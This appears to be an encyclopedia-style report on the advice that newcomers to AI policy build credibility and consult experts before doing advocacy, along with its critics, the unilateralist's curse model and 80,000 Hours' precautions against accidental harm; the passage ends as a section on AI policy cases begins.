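# The "first, do no harm" caution norm for newcomers to AI policy, and its critics

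## What newcomers to AI policy were told, and by whom

From 2017 on, several influential advisers recommended that people worried about artificial intelligence spend some years preparing before they try to get governments to act on it. Their advice, the caution norm for short, was that newcomers to AI policy should learn how the technology and the government work, build credibility and consult more experienced people before they push proposals or do outreach (contact with lawmakers, officials, journalists or the public meant to change what they think or do about AI). The advisers feared that early mistakes could do lasting harm. Since 2023 the norm's loudest critics have been pause advocates, who campaign publicly for a halt or slowdown in the development of the most capable systems.

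Most of the advice came from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good per unit of effort, and a few organisations close to it. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that worked on large questions about humanity's prospects. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want their work to do good. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and it dates its work on AI safety to 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

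These advisers distinguished AI policy, the work of shaping and carrying out decisions about AI in companies as well as governments, from AI strategy, the research into which decisions would be good. The case for caution began with the poor state of AI strategy in 2017.

### The argument for waiting

The fullest statement of the case is Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn was then project manager of FHI's AI strategy programme and had been the institute's main recruiter for over a year, though he wrote in a personal capacity. His argument runs roughly like this:

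1. Nobody yet knows which policies would make the transition to advanced AI go better, because the strategic questions underneath are unresolved and often badly defined.
2. Policies are hard to reverse once a government has started down a road.
3. Research can answer enough of the strategic questions for concrete recommendations to follow.
4. So, a few robust recommendations aside, people should hold back their proposals until the strategic picture is clear, and meanwhile gain skills and positions from which they can act.

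Flynn thought nobody had good answers to questions such as whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI lab, and whether there should be strict liability for AI accidents. In an endnote he wrote that he had heard thoughtful people give at least minimally plausible arguments that antitrust law, government regulation and drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might be good. He added that these people were exploring possibilities and that he found the arguments very counter-intuitive. But if nobody can yet rule such arguments out, a newcomer's sense of which laws are obviously good is not very reliable.

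Flynn thought that sorting the questions out would take "disentanglement research", meaning work in an area where even the core concepts and methods are unsettled. (The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Disentanglement research* credits him with the term.) He thought the talent for it was rare and hard to identify in advance, and said he had tried it himself and failed. He gave Nick Bostrom, the philosopher at FHI, as an example of someone who could do it. Until a few such people made progress, he thought, a large majority of those interested in the field, "even extremely talented people", would find it difficult to contribute directly.

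Uncertainty is a reason to wait when policy is path dependent, meaning that early choices tend to make later alternatives harder to reach. Flynn pointed out that it is difficult to pass the exact opposite of a law that people recently lobbied for and passed, and that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. When mistakes are this hard to reverse, acting may close off options for everybody that waiting would keep open. If a government could instead drop a bad law as easily as it adopted it, trying a proposal that was about as likely to help as to hurt would risk little and teach something.

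Flynn did think newcomers could take three recommendations to governments despite the uncertainty: fund safety research, commit to a common good principle (roughly, that advanced AI should benefit everyone) and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested that governments jointly fund research projects in geopolitically neutral countries, with open membership. One reviewer of the draft flagged the list as potentially controversial. Miles Brundage, another FHI researcher, commented that big new projects might leak information and politicise the subject, and that governments could instead subsidise existing developers who open themselves up to inspections. He also wrote that arms races are probably bad, but that there are many imaginable ways to avoid them and "we don't really know what the best approach is yet". A newcomer who took Flynn's recommendations to a lawmaker's office in 2017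 could have suggested a general direction, but little specific enough to put in a bill.

Flynn expected the waiting to end, perhaps abruptly. If the research went slowly and AI developed quickly, the window for a "massive, sophisticated mobilization of altruistic talent" might be very narrow, and he wanted people in place before it opened. He therefore advised readers to build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that would help them achieve more later. He suggested that they go to graduate school, take internships and look for influential roles, especially in the US federal government, even where the odds of getting one were low.

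The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", with no explanation, so the label is not evidence against any particular step of the argument.

The "wide consensus in the community" that Flynn invoked against premature proposals deserved somewhat less weight in 2017 than the phrase suggests, because agreement among people who read one another's drafts is weaker evidence than the same agreement reached separately. Flynn thanked Brundage, Allan Dafoe, Michael Page and Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for comments on his draft. Brundage in turn thanked Flynn, Dafoe and Page in his *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), written for 80,000 Hours. Both made clear that the people they thanked did not necessarily agree with them, and some of Flynn's reviewers plainly did not.

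### What waiting costs

The most developed objection came from a commenter on Flynn's post called klevanoff, who claimed "an inside vantage point". klevanoff agreed with most of the post, including its point about path dependence, but drew the opposite lesson. If early choices constrain later policy, klevanoff argued, strategists who hold back leave those choices to other actors, most of whom care less about rigour and welfare. Inaction by strategists would "mean the implementation of less considered policy", because policy would come regardless. China had released a national AI strategy a few months earlier. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had a dedicated AI programme and was hiring. Policymakers who had paid little attention to AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, had noticed Vladimir Putin's comments that month on AI's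 strategic importance.

On this account, reputations are also path-dependent. People who gain influence early tend to have more of it later, so a strategist who arrives years afterwards with a better proposal may find that officials already have advisers. Early movers also affect whether officials first see AI as a safety problem or as a source of military advantage, and that first impression shapes the later debate. Publishing a proposal also prompts other people, including critics, to work on it, and because research rarely becomes policy overnight, they have time to find its faults.

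klevanoff's remaining argument was that small, reversible mistakes teach, and that the same mistakes made later would probably cost more. This one is weaker, and klevanoff saw why: people may not know beforehand which of their actions are reversible. That was Flynn's worry in the first place. klevanoff suggested research into path dependence in policymaking, which is sensible but puts research ahead of action once again.

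The forecast that AI would not stay neglected for long came true, although wide public attention came only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. That timing supports Flynn's advice better than the forecast does, because someone who followed the advice in September 2017 had five years before the rush, enough for a law degree and a first job or two in government. But others could set the terms of AI policy during those years. klevanoff asked only that the community question its consensus and consider how much uncertainty it was willing to accept, not that it act immediately.

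Other readers doubted that research would ever clear the bottleneck. One thought it plausible that people would do better to start iterating and learn from the feedback. Another, who had experience of the medical establishment, wrote that ten smart effective altruists theorising about it from outside would produce nonsense that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. This reader considered governments and AI companies similarly complex. The objection undercuts Flynn's reason for waiting but not his career advice, since it implies that people should go and work in such institutions.

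### Building credibility for a "crunch time"

Nearly four years later, the research had not produced the answers it was meant to. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and had commented on Flynn's draft, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that the field lacked what he called strategic clarity. (Longtermists give great moral weight to effects on the far future.) He meant knowing which intermediate goals, such as a given law, would make good outcomes from AI more likely. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing candidate goals with other "veterans" and found very little consensus on which were even net positive. They could not agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years before, partly because there were now more veterans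 and hence more views.

This complicates the third step of Flynn's argument. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to produce strategic clarity, and he was not sure the field had much more of it than when they began. If clarity may not come, people advised to wait for it could wait indefinitely.

Muehlhauser gave the same advice for a different reason. He reasoned that when nobody can tell which goal to push, people should choose projects and jobs more for what they would learn and the career capital they would gain. One good option was to spend years working and learning in the field, and so gain credibility that was "both deserved and perceived". Both kinds matter because an expert unknown to officials changes little, and a trusted adviser with a bad idea is dangerous. Working in government or at a leading AI company would also show people what incentives and constraints decision-makers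 face, which might help with the strategic questions. He called all this fairly tentative and hoped that some readers would pursue quite different strategies, provided they took care to avoid accidental harm.

The preparation was for what he called "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years in which people might make the decisions that matter most for how transformative AI turns out. If such a period came before 2100, he thought it most likely to begin between 2025 and 2060 and to last two to fifteen years. Many of the decisions would fall to technology and national security policymakers in the US, China and a few other places, to AI companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps to a few key semiconductor firms. He offered these as guesses and did not argue for them.

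When Muehlhauser wrote in 2021, the early end of that range was only four years away. Someone who began many years of dedicated service then would be well established if crunch time began in 2040, but still junior if it began in 2025. He also granted in a note that many of the most important decisions might come before any crunch time.

Muehlhauser's own uncertainty eased sooner than someone following a long training plan would have expected. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, published in April 2023, he recalled having written, about two years earlier, that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals would help. "Much has changed since then", he wrote, and he listed twelve goals for US policy that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. His employer, Coefficient Giving, had also adopted a more urgent tone by November 2025, when it wrote of "a narrow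 window to implement technical and policy safeguards".

### Career advice at 80,000 Hours, 2017 to 2026

Most newcomers probably learned of the caution norm from career guides, which gave it a paragraph or two among tips on degrees and internships. In the 2017 guide, Brundage wrote that the stakes in long-term policy are high and that people could do "more harm than good by mistake", for instance by making an arms race more likely. He therefore advised them to be cautious and to base their efforts on detailed discussion with experts. The guide does not use the medical maxim "first, do no harm", which is a convenient label for the norm.

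Brundage's primary recommendation was to "dive in headfirst", by which he meant learning as much as possible, meeting others in the field, developing skills and trying to solve the problems. He rated research above advocacy for the moment because there were few good proposals to advocate, though he expected that advocacy might eventually become critical. He also used path dependence to argue for haste, writing that some questions were better addressed early, while fewer views and interests were "locked-in". This is compatible with Flynn's position, because Brundage wanted to hurry research and Flynn wanted to delay lobbying. Whether path dependence favours acting early or waiting therefore depends on the activity.

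80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) urged a significant number of people to build expertise for US policy work. The organisation stated the norm most plainly in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (2021). It advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning about the issues and about government, meeting key people and doing research, "rather than pushing for a specific proposal", because AI policy is deeply complicated and easy to make worse by accident. On this risk, it referred readers to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic of several well-meaning people to act where the rest would hold off. It also wanted entrants to have excellent judgement, caution and a willingness to work with others, and suggested that they test themselves early by seeing how well they got on with people already in the field.

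Then ChatGPT arrived and interest in regulating AI grew. In a 2023 review of careers in AI governance and coordination, 80,000 Hours still saw "no roadmap", and still told people early in their careers to build career capital first. But it now listed advocacy and lobbying among its six main categories of work. It said that slowing or halting the development of more powerful models might at some point be the best course, and that advocates could demand this of companies or governments. It advised anyone planning to speak in public to first study the subject deeply and consult others, particularly people they respected but might disagree with on tactics. It supported this advice with a separate article on accidental harm.

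Brundage (2024) also revisited the subject in career advice first published in April 2024, calling his "old career advice doc" "basically obsolete" without identifying the document. He said this was because the field changes so fast, with organisations and government roles that had not existed when he started out, so he was not retracting the warning about harm. He did put more emphasis on timing, saying that a policy paper can come too early, when it is too abstract for anyone to use, or too late, when it is specific but the moment has passed.

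*The US AI policy landscape*, published by 80,000 Hours in November 2025, introduced readers to "policy windows", the hard-to-predict moments when action on an issue suddenly becomes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*. On other issues, evidence has to build up for years before Congress acts. The lesson for careers was to build expertise and connections early, because there may be no time once a window opens.

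*AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours' current page on federal work, lists as an advantage of government jobs that policy windows "can open and close quickly" and people inside government can act when they open. Among the drawbacks, it lists a higher risk of inadvertent harm than on most other governance paths, since reversing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report. It cites the opioid crisis as a caution about laws that seem obvious when they pass. Congress legislated in 2016 and 2018 with broad public support, mainly to deal with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022, driven by illegally produced fentanyl.

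This page does not include the 2021 instruction to spend the first few years without pushing a specific proposal. 80,000 Hours now tells people who lack career capital to become known for their knowledge of policy, partly by writing online about AI policy questions, which means publishing opinions fairly soon. It advises people who want to use policy windows to be in government before they open. That advice suits a US citizen with several years to spare, since most federal roles require citizenship and 80,000 Hours calls the path to influence long. It is less useful to someone who believes the important window is open now.

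## The unilateralist's curse: why independent good judgement can produce too much action

The unilateralist's curse leads a group to take harmful actions too often, even if every member has good judgement, because the most optimistic person decides for the rest. The standard account is Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, first circulated as an FHI working paper in 2013. Their examples don't include AI policy, but one is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, when many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

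### The model

Suppose N people are each considering the same project. Its true value to the common good is V*, which none of them knows. Each person's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent and average zero. Each person acts if their estimate is positive.

If the project is harmful, V* is negative, and a person holds back only when their error is too small to make the estimate positive. The probability of that is F(−V*), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, meaning the probability that an error is no larger than a given number. All N people hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

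1 − F(−V*)^N

If V* = −1 and errors follow a standard normal distribution, a typical error is about as large as the harm, and one person considering the project alone goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead rises to about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. The winning bidder tends to overpay because the winner is usually the person who most overestimated the item's value. As the number of independent estimates grows, their average gets closer to the true value, but the highest estimate, which determines the outcome, gets further above it. Good projects do not face the opposite problem, because one person's mistaken caution does not stop others from acting.

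In the model, everyone's errors are the same size, but newcomers presumably make larger ones. A person whose errors are typically twice as large as the others' would go ahead with the same harmful project 31% of the time, about twice as often as they would. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might have morally important experiences, adds that people who are more prone to error will probably also do a worse job of carrying out the project.

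### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good in such a situation should become just enough less likely to act alone, or to block an action alone, to cancel the curse. They described three ways to do this.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which is roughly the consultation that the caution norm recommends. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a tricky question correctly 90% of the time. The chance that none of them wrongly goes ahead is 35%. If criticism from colleagues and outsiders cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, the essay's illustrative figure, that chance would rise to 74%. But talking takes time, people may not know who else is considering the same project, and well-informed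 people often still disagree.

Someone who cannot consult others can adjust their own estimate. Their decision matters only if nobody else acts, so they should estimate the project's value assuming that everyone else has considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much caution this requires when project values follow a standard normal distribution. With two people, each should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. At the four-person threshold, the chance that somebody carries out a project worth −1 falls from about 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. This is a good trade-off if everyone can do the calculation and knows how many others there are.

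A later post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, examines a simpler case, in which each person has only a good or a bad impression of a risky scientific paper. Suppose three people have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and each plans to publish if their impression is good. One of them has a good impression but notices that her choice matters only if the other two have bad ones. Two bad impressions against one good one leave a 25% chance that publishing would help, so she should stay silent. But the others can reason in the same way and stay silent whatever they think. She would then learn nothing from their silence and should trust her own impression after all. They can escape this circle if each person acts on a good impression only some of the time, at random.

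With fifteen such people, each should act on a favourable impression about 15% of the time. The formulas in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* imply that the group would then publish a harmful paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own impression. It would also fail to publish a good paper 18% of the time. A majority vote would work much better than each person reasoning carefully alone, getting either kind of paper wrong less than 2% of the time.

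Most people do not reason this carefully. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports that people in Holt and Sherman's 1994 bidding experiments bid 3.78 on average, when a bidder who allowed for the winner's curse would have bid about 3.00. In a version without the curse, the average bid was 2.03, almost exactly the right amount. Firms in US federal auctions seem to do much better, but they bid repeatedly and find out what they bought. Someone lobbying on AI for the first time has had no such practice.

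Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. In one game, each member of a group receives a private clue about which of two boxes holds a prize, and the group opens box A unless even one member chooses box B. Baldava later rebuilt this game as a computer simulation in *Unilateralist*. Lewis and colleagues found that people often acted when their own information only slightly favoured it, even though others might know more. People also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from doing something that looked desirable. Groups still usually acted too often, but this dislike reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Those conditions may have held in AI policy in 2017, when few people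 worked on it and many of them thought the stakes enormous. They fit the field less well now that many more people can act.

The remaining remedy is for a person to leave the decision to the group, even while still believing that the project is good. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's tilt towards action, though it would not correct that person's own mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues preferred following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote or, where no vote is possible, imagining how one would go. They cited the American microbiologists who in 1974 agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on guidelines.

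Deciding by vote requires settling who should get to vote. People who think an initiative is harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can act leans towards action. A poll of AI lobbyists on whether to lobby would lean towards lobbying for this reason, while a poll of people who had chosen research over lobbying would lean against it.

### When one objection is enough

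The curse also works in reverse. When any one member of a group can block an action (the spoiler case), the most pessimistic member decides and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of the veto in the United Nations Security Council. MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, called the problem the "bureaucrat's curse". Zack M. Davis (2020) applied it to censorship in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. A reviewer who suppresses a post that the other reviewers think harmless is acting unilaterally, just like an author who publishes against everyone's advice. Davis suspected that some people who invoked the curse to keep others quiet were really protecting a group's power.

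Newcomers who consult several advisers face the same difficulty, because they must decide how much disagreement should stop them. Suppose five people assess each project, with the same errors as before, and each objects if their estimate is negative. The table compares a good project (V* = +1) with a bad one (V* = −1). The figures are this report's own calculations from the model.

| Rule | Good project blocked | Bad project proceeds |
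|---|---|---|
| One person in favour is enough | 0.01% | 58% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Two objections stop the project | 18% | 0.3% |
| One objection stops the project | 58% | 0.01% |

A newcomer who drops a project whenever any one of five advisers dislikes it will therefore drop most of the good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful the bad projects are. If good and bad projects are equally common and advisers judge both equally well, moving from majority rule to a two-objection rule makes sense only if a bad project does more than about five times as much harm as a good one does good. Moving from two objections to one makes sense only if the ratio is above about 150. A ratio that high might be plausible for publishing instructions for a weapon, but it is much less plausible for a policy paper.

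### How well policy work fits

The model assumes that everyone wants the same thing, that their errors are independent, and that one person can bring about the action alone. Policy work meets some of these conditions much better than others.

A newcomer can arrange a meeting with a legislative aide without asking anyone, but the meeting settles little. The aide hears from many people, the legislator has to take an interest, and a bill then needs a majority. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, pointed out that many institutions can tolerate optimistic individuals because later stages catch their mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since drug development has many later stages that can detect them. Passing a law is closer to the spoiler case, because so many people can block it. If a hundred newcomers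 each consider a meeting that would itself do a little harm, about 16 of them will wrongly go ahead. The harm adds up, but no single optimist decides for the other 99. The model is more relevant to a meeting that puts an important office off the subject for years, since no later stage corrects that.

A first mass-media campaign fits better, because if it turns AI risk into a partisan issue, everyone else who works on the subject has to deal with the result. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes a case in which nine organisations correctly judge that it is too early to bring a topic into national politics and the tenth does so anyway. The essay adds that being the first to act is some evidence of acting too early. But a campaign also needs money, journalists and an audience, so one organisation can rarely mount it alone. If the campaign required two of the ten organisations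 to make the same mistake, the risk would fall from 65% to 26%.

The campaigners may not share the others' aims, either. The model covers disagreements about what would happen if AI development were or weren't paused, but some people disagree about how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits. In that case, conformity means that one side gives way to the other, not that an error is corrected. The argument is also strongest for the first campaign, because once somebody has made AI a national issue, a second group's restraint cannot undo that.

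The unilateralist's curse applies best to hazardous information. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, and one person can often spread it irreversibly. Two leading journals rejected a paper by scientists who had synthesised the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, before PLOS One published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Whatever the reasons for the two rejections, one acceptance was enough to make the work public. Consultation is also harder with hazardous information than with other matters, because explaining the information to an adviser spreads it further.

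AI developers faced a version of this problem in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the language model GPT-2 and explained that the company was withholding the full version for fear of malicious use. Two master's students then built their own version and released it. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that many other people could do the same, and that such models were useful for countering machine-written text. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a large number of people who could act is a reason for each of them to be more cautious. But that reasoning assumes that restraint can prevent a release, and if somebody else is certain to release the model soon, one person's restraint only delays it. The students were right about how easy replication would become. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) noted that training a model of that class from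 scratch now cost about $20, and by then much larger models were openly available.

The assumption that newcomers to AI policy most plainly break is independence, because so many of them learned from the same few advisers. Shared teaching makes an outlier less likely, but it also makes a vote less useful. If half the variance in five people's errors comes from a shared source, then in the same model the chance that at least one of them acts on a project worth −1 falls from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority wrongly supports it rises from 3% to about 11%. If they share the whole error, both chances are 16%, the same as for one person. Shared errors can also lead to too much caution. If the advisers wrongly believe that a good project would backfire, the people they taught will tend to believe it too, and a newcomer who consults five of them may learn little more than from consulting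 one.

A commenter on David Hornbein's 2020 LessWrong forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* illustrated this with a population in which 90% take their opinions from a single guru. Whatever the guru favours looks like a joint decision and whatever the guru opposes looks unilateral, even if the other 10% follow many different teachers and have all concluded that the guru is wrong. A newcomer will therefore usually learn more from one experienced outsider, such as a former congressional staffer with no ties to effective altruism, than from another adviser in the same circle.

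### The historical objection

Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history may count against their principle, since much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of their actions. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War, to the press. Most of the other people with access presumably thought that leaking the papers would do harm, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. In a 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas had gone further, conceding that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Catholic Church. They called this "embarrassing for our argumentation", and the published version omits the example.

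"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies to cases like Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, where acting alone seems to have been right. One is that people may remember unilateral successes better than unilateral failures, which is plausible, although nobody has counted. Another is that the vote on whether to act might include more people, since many outsiders might have wanted Ellsberg to leak the papers. This second reply is weak because the outsiders had not read the papers, and anyone who can add voters whenever the result looks wrong can justify almost anything.

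A better reply is that the curse may have done good by accident. If people in the past deferred far too much to authority, a tendency towards rash individual action would have moved them closer to the right amount of deference. The 2013 working paper also suggested that the innovators of the past may simply have been lucky, having in effect placed one enormous bet on science that happened to succeed. If they were lucky, people should follow the principle of conformity now. But if the curse was offsetting too much deference, and people still defer too much, then removing only the curse would make things worse.

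Hornbein argued that people still defer too much. Dissenters lose friends, funding and promotions, most people tend to go along with a group, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. His counterexamples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. But both were defying people who did not share their aims, so the model does not apply to them. Another commenter on Hornbein's post observed that it applies much better to effective altruism, because similar ideas of the common good drew most of its members together. But newcomers to the movement look to a few established organisations for advice, jobs and grants, so they also face several of the pressures Hornbein listed. Whether the movement's members are on balance too bold or too deferential is an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

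Armstrong thought that existing institutions keep the curse in check in most areas, and that it matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He put future AI in all three groups. Hornbein accepted that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, but thought that their dangers were already widely understood and that altruists acting alone were at most a minor part of them. He concluded that people who want others to hold back should argue from specific harms, because a general warning mostly reinforces people's existing tendency to defer.

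## How a newcomer could do lasting harm, and the precautions advised

Hornbein wanted people who urge restraint to name the harm they fear. Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel had already tried this in 2018, in 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which the organisation has since revised. Someone who sets back a small field damages the work of everyone else in it, whereas a novelist who cannot find a publisher has wasted only their own time. 80,000 Hours thinks AI policy and strategy "might be the very riskiest" problem it recommends.

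### What makes a field fragile

80,000 Hours calls a field fragile if one person's mistakes can easily set back everybody in it. Global health is relatively safe because it is enormous, nearly everyone agrees it is worthwhile, and people can often measure whether a programme worked. In AI policy, people dispute whether the central problem is real, success is hard to measure, and progress depends on cooperation between groups whose interests conflict.

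These conditions make mistakes harder to notice and contain. A newcomer who gets no feedback can repeat a bad pitch for months. Officials who cannot find an expert consensus tend to judge an idea by the people who bring it to them. Opponents also have a reason to publicise a field's worst mistakes.

Part of this description is now out of date. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A newcomer's article is therefore unlikely to be most readers' introduction to the idea. 80,000 Hours itself thinks early choices matter much less in large, established fields. But feedback is still poor, and the opponents now include the US president.

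### How the damage would happen

The most obvious danger is that a newcomer promotes something that a more competent person would have known was a mistake. 80,000 Hours counts tactlessness among such mistakes. Its example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. Infections on his unit fell sharply, but he fell out with colleagues, the hospital demoted him, and the doctors abandoned handwashing. Thousands of patients died before later researchers proved him right. Because the established doctors were wrong, the example is a better argument for learning to communicate than for deferring to a field's established members.

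People can also do harm by saying something true. Someone who warns that a new technology could serve as a weapon, hoping politicians will act, may bring it to the attention of people who want to use it. *Managing risk in the EA policy space* (Hilton, 2019) included information hazards among the risks of policy work. In the version most relevant to AI, a campaigner convinces a government that some technology is achievable and would give it a decisive advantage, and the government races to build it. This was a more serious worry in 2019 than it is now, because most defence officials already know that AI has military uses.

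A newcomer's mistakes can also damage other people's reputations. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who takes a half-developed idea to every millionaire donor likely to be interested and strikes them all as naive. The donors reject the idea and become less willing to meet the next person with a similar one. The same could happen with legislative aides. An extreme case is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said he was making money to give away on effective altruist principles. His fraud conviction hurt the whole movement. But he was rich and famous, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that little-known projects seldom attract much attention when they fail.

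First impressions can last, as 80,000 Hours learned from its early promotion of "earning to give", taking a well-paid job, often in finance, to donate. The organisation was not confident that this was the best option, but it was an easy way to get coverage. It has since said several times that most people should not do it, but many still think it is its top recommendation. Early messages can persist because most people give an organisation only a moment's attention, journalists draw on earlier coverage, and the first message attracts recruits who agree with it. AI safety has a similar problem with the image of killer robots, although that image more likely came from films than from any newcomer. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Donald Trump was still responding to it in September 2026, when he said that "the robots will not be taking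 over".

If first impressions last, however, good ones should last too. An able person who reaches an official first can do unusual good, so this danger is also a reason for able people to hurry, even though it is a reason for others to wait.

Competent work can still leave things worse if it displaces better work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian, and a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance decides not to. A newcomer who announces a plan to brief a state legislature may similarly lead a more experienced group to work on something else. The loss is greatest if the newcomer then drops the plan. Several people told 80,000 Hours that they had decided not to start a local effective altruism group because one already existed, but the existing group then became inactive. 80,000 Hours also warns of the opposite mistake,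 in which qualified people see a gap but wait for somebody better to fill it.

Hilton also worried about polarisation. If one major party takes up a cause, the other may start to oppose it, and the risk depends partly on who makes the proposal. Hilton thought a right-wing idea would be less likely to become partisan if a left-wing politician suggested it. Newcomers whose contacts all belong to one party may not anticipate this opposition.

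### The precautions as a procedure

Put in order, 80,000 Hours' main precautions come to roughly this:

1. Compare the available options and drop any that might set the field back, as long as a good one remains.
2. Work under supervision at an established organisation, usually for at least one to three years, before leading high-stakes or independent projects. Highly technical areas may take longer.
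3. If a promising approach seems neglected, find out why. Others may have tried it and failed, or may know of a flaw.
4. Show the plan to informed people and ask whether they expect it to do harm, how much, and how confident they are.
5. Stop if a significant minority expects it to do significant harm.
6. Otherwise begin with steps that are easy to reverse, and look for advisers who will object as the project grows.

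The advice is to drop risky options outright, even those that seem likely to do more good than harm, because that judgment depends on getting the details right. The winner's curse also applies when a person chooses among their own plans, because the one that looks best out of ten is probably one they have overestimated.

80,000 Hours does not say how large a "significant minority" is. With five advisers it might mean two, a threshold that in the previous section's model blocked nearly all bad projects but also 18% of good ones. It also matters whether the newcomer asks if the project will help or if it will do harm. Doubts that it will help are little reason to stop, especially from advisers who have not thought about it much, because some people will be unexcited by any project, and if it fails the newcomer has mostly wasted their own time. But advisers who expect harm are predicting that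 other people will suffer it, and 80,000 Hours regards anyone who proceeds despite many such warnings as a unilateralist.

Suppose a newcomer wants to campaign for a state AI bill and consults six people. The newcomer can still go ahead if four of them think the bill has no chance, but should stop if two think the campaign would turn the committee chair against all AI legislation, even if the other four are enthusiastic. Futility and harm can overlap, because 80,000 Hours also counts mediocre work and diverted funding as ways of doing harm. An adviser who calls a project useless may be thinking of the staff and money it would take from a better one, so it is worth asking whether they expect it to do harm or only to fail.

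Plans need more checking when the stakes are higher, so a campaign for a major change in government policy needs much more than a few university events. Hilton, who drew mainly on experience in the UK, added that the risk comes mostly from how, where and to whom someone makes a proposal, and that a small proposal is not necessarily safe. Creating a commissioner for future generations for the whole UK would be a sizeable reform, but Hilton considered it low-risk to suggest because Wales already had one. A meeting with junior civil servants calls for less care than one with the prime minister.

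Hilton had met researchers who were afraid to make any policy suggestions, and people with no experience who were planning campaigns that could do harm. He told the researchers to make suggestions and talk to government departments, though he accepted that their ideas "may well be terrible", and told the campaigners to consider the risks carefully. Most outsiders have no platform, and dozens of other groups are competing for the same officials' attention, so a bad suggestion from a researcher will usually have no effect. Hilton still supported the advice to learn first, because he had found that a year or two of work on a policy area could drastically change his views of it.

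80,000 Hours makes an exception for emergencies. Some people who could help with COVID-19 had no time to train for a year first, and it thinks their inexperience was a reason to be careful, but that not all of them should have held back. It offers no test for what counts as an emergency. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within two years could reasonably claim the exception, unlike someone who expects them in twenty.

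The procedure works only if the people who need it follow it. When 80,000 Hours announced the article in October 2018, in *New article*, it predicted that cautious people, "the folks who least need this advice", would be the most likely to take it to heart. This is a serious limitation where the unilateralist's curse applies, because the most optimistic person is among the least likely to listen. The advice could then fail to prevent a reckless campaign while discouraging someone who would have run a better one.

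### Cases in AI policy

The best-documented cases of backlash mostly involve experienced or well-funded people. This is weak evidence that newcomers are harmless, because any damage they did would leave little trace. An aide who finds a pitch naive may not reply to the next email, and as Hilton observed, senior figures rarely stay in touch with people who failed to persuade them.

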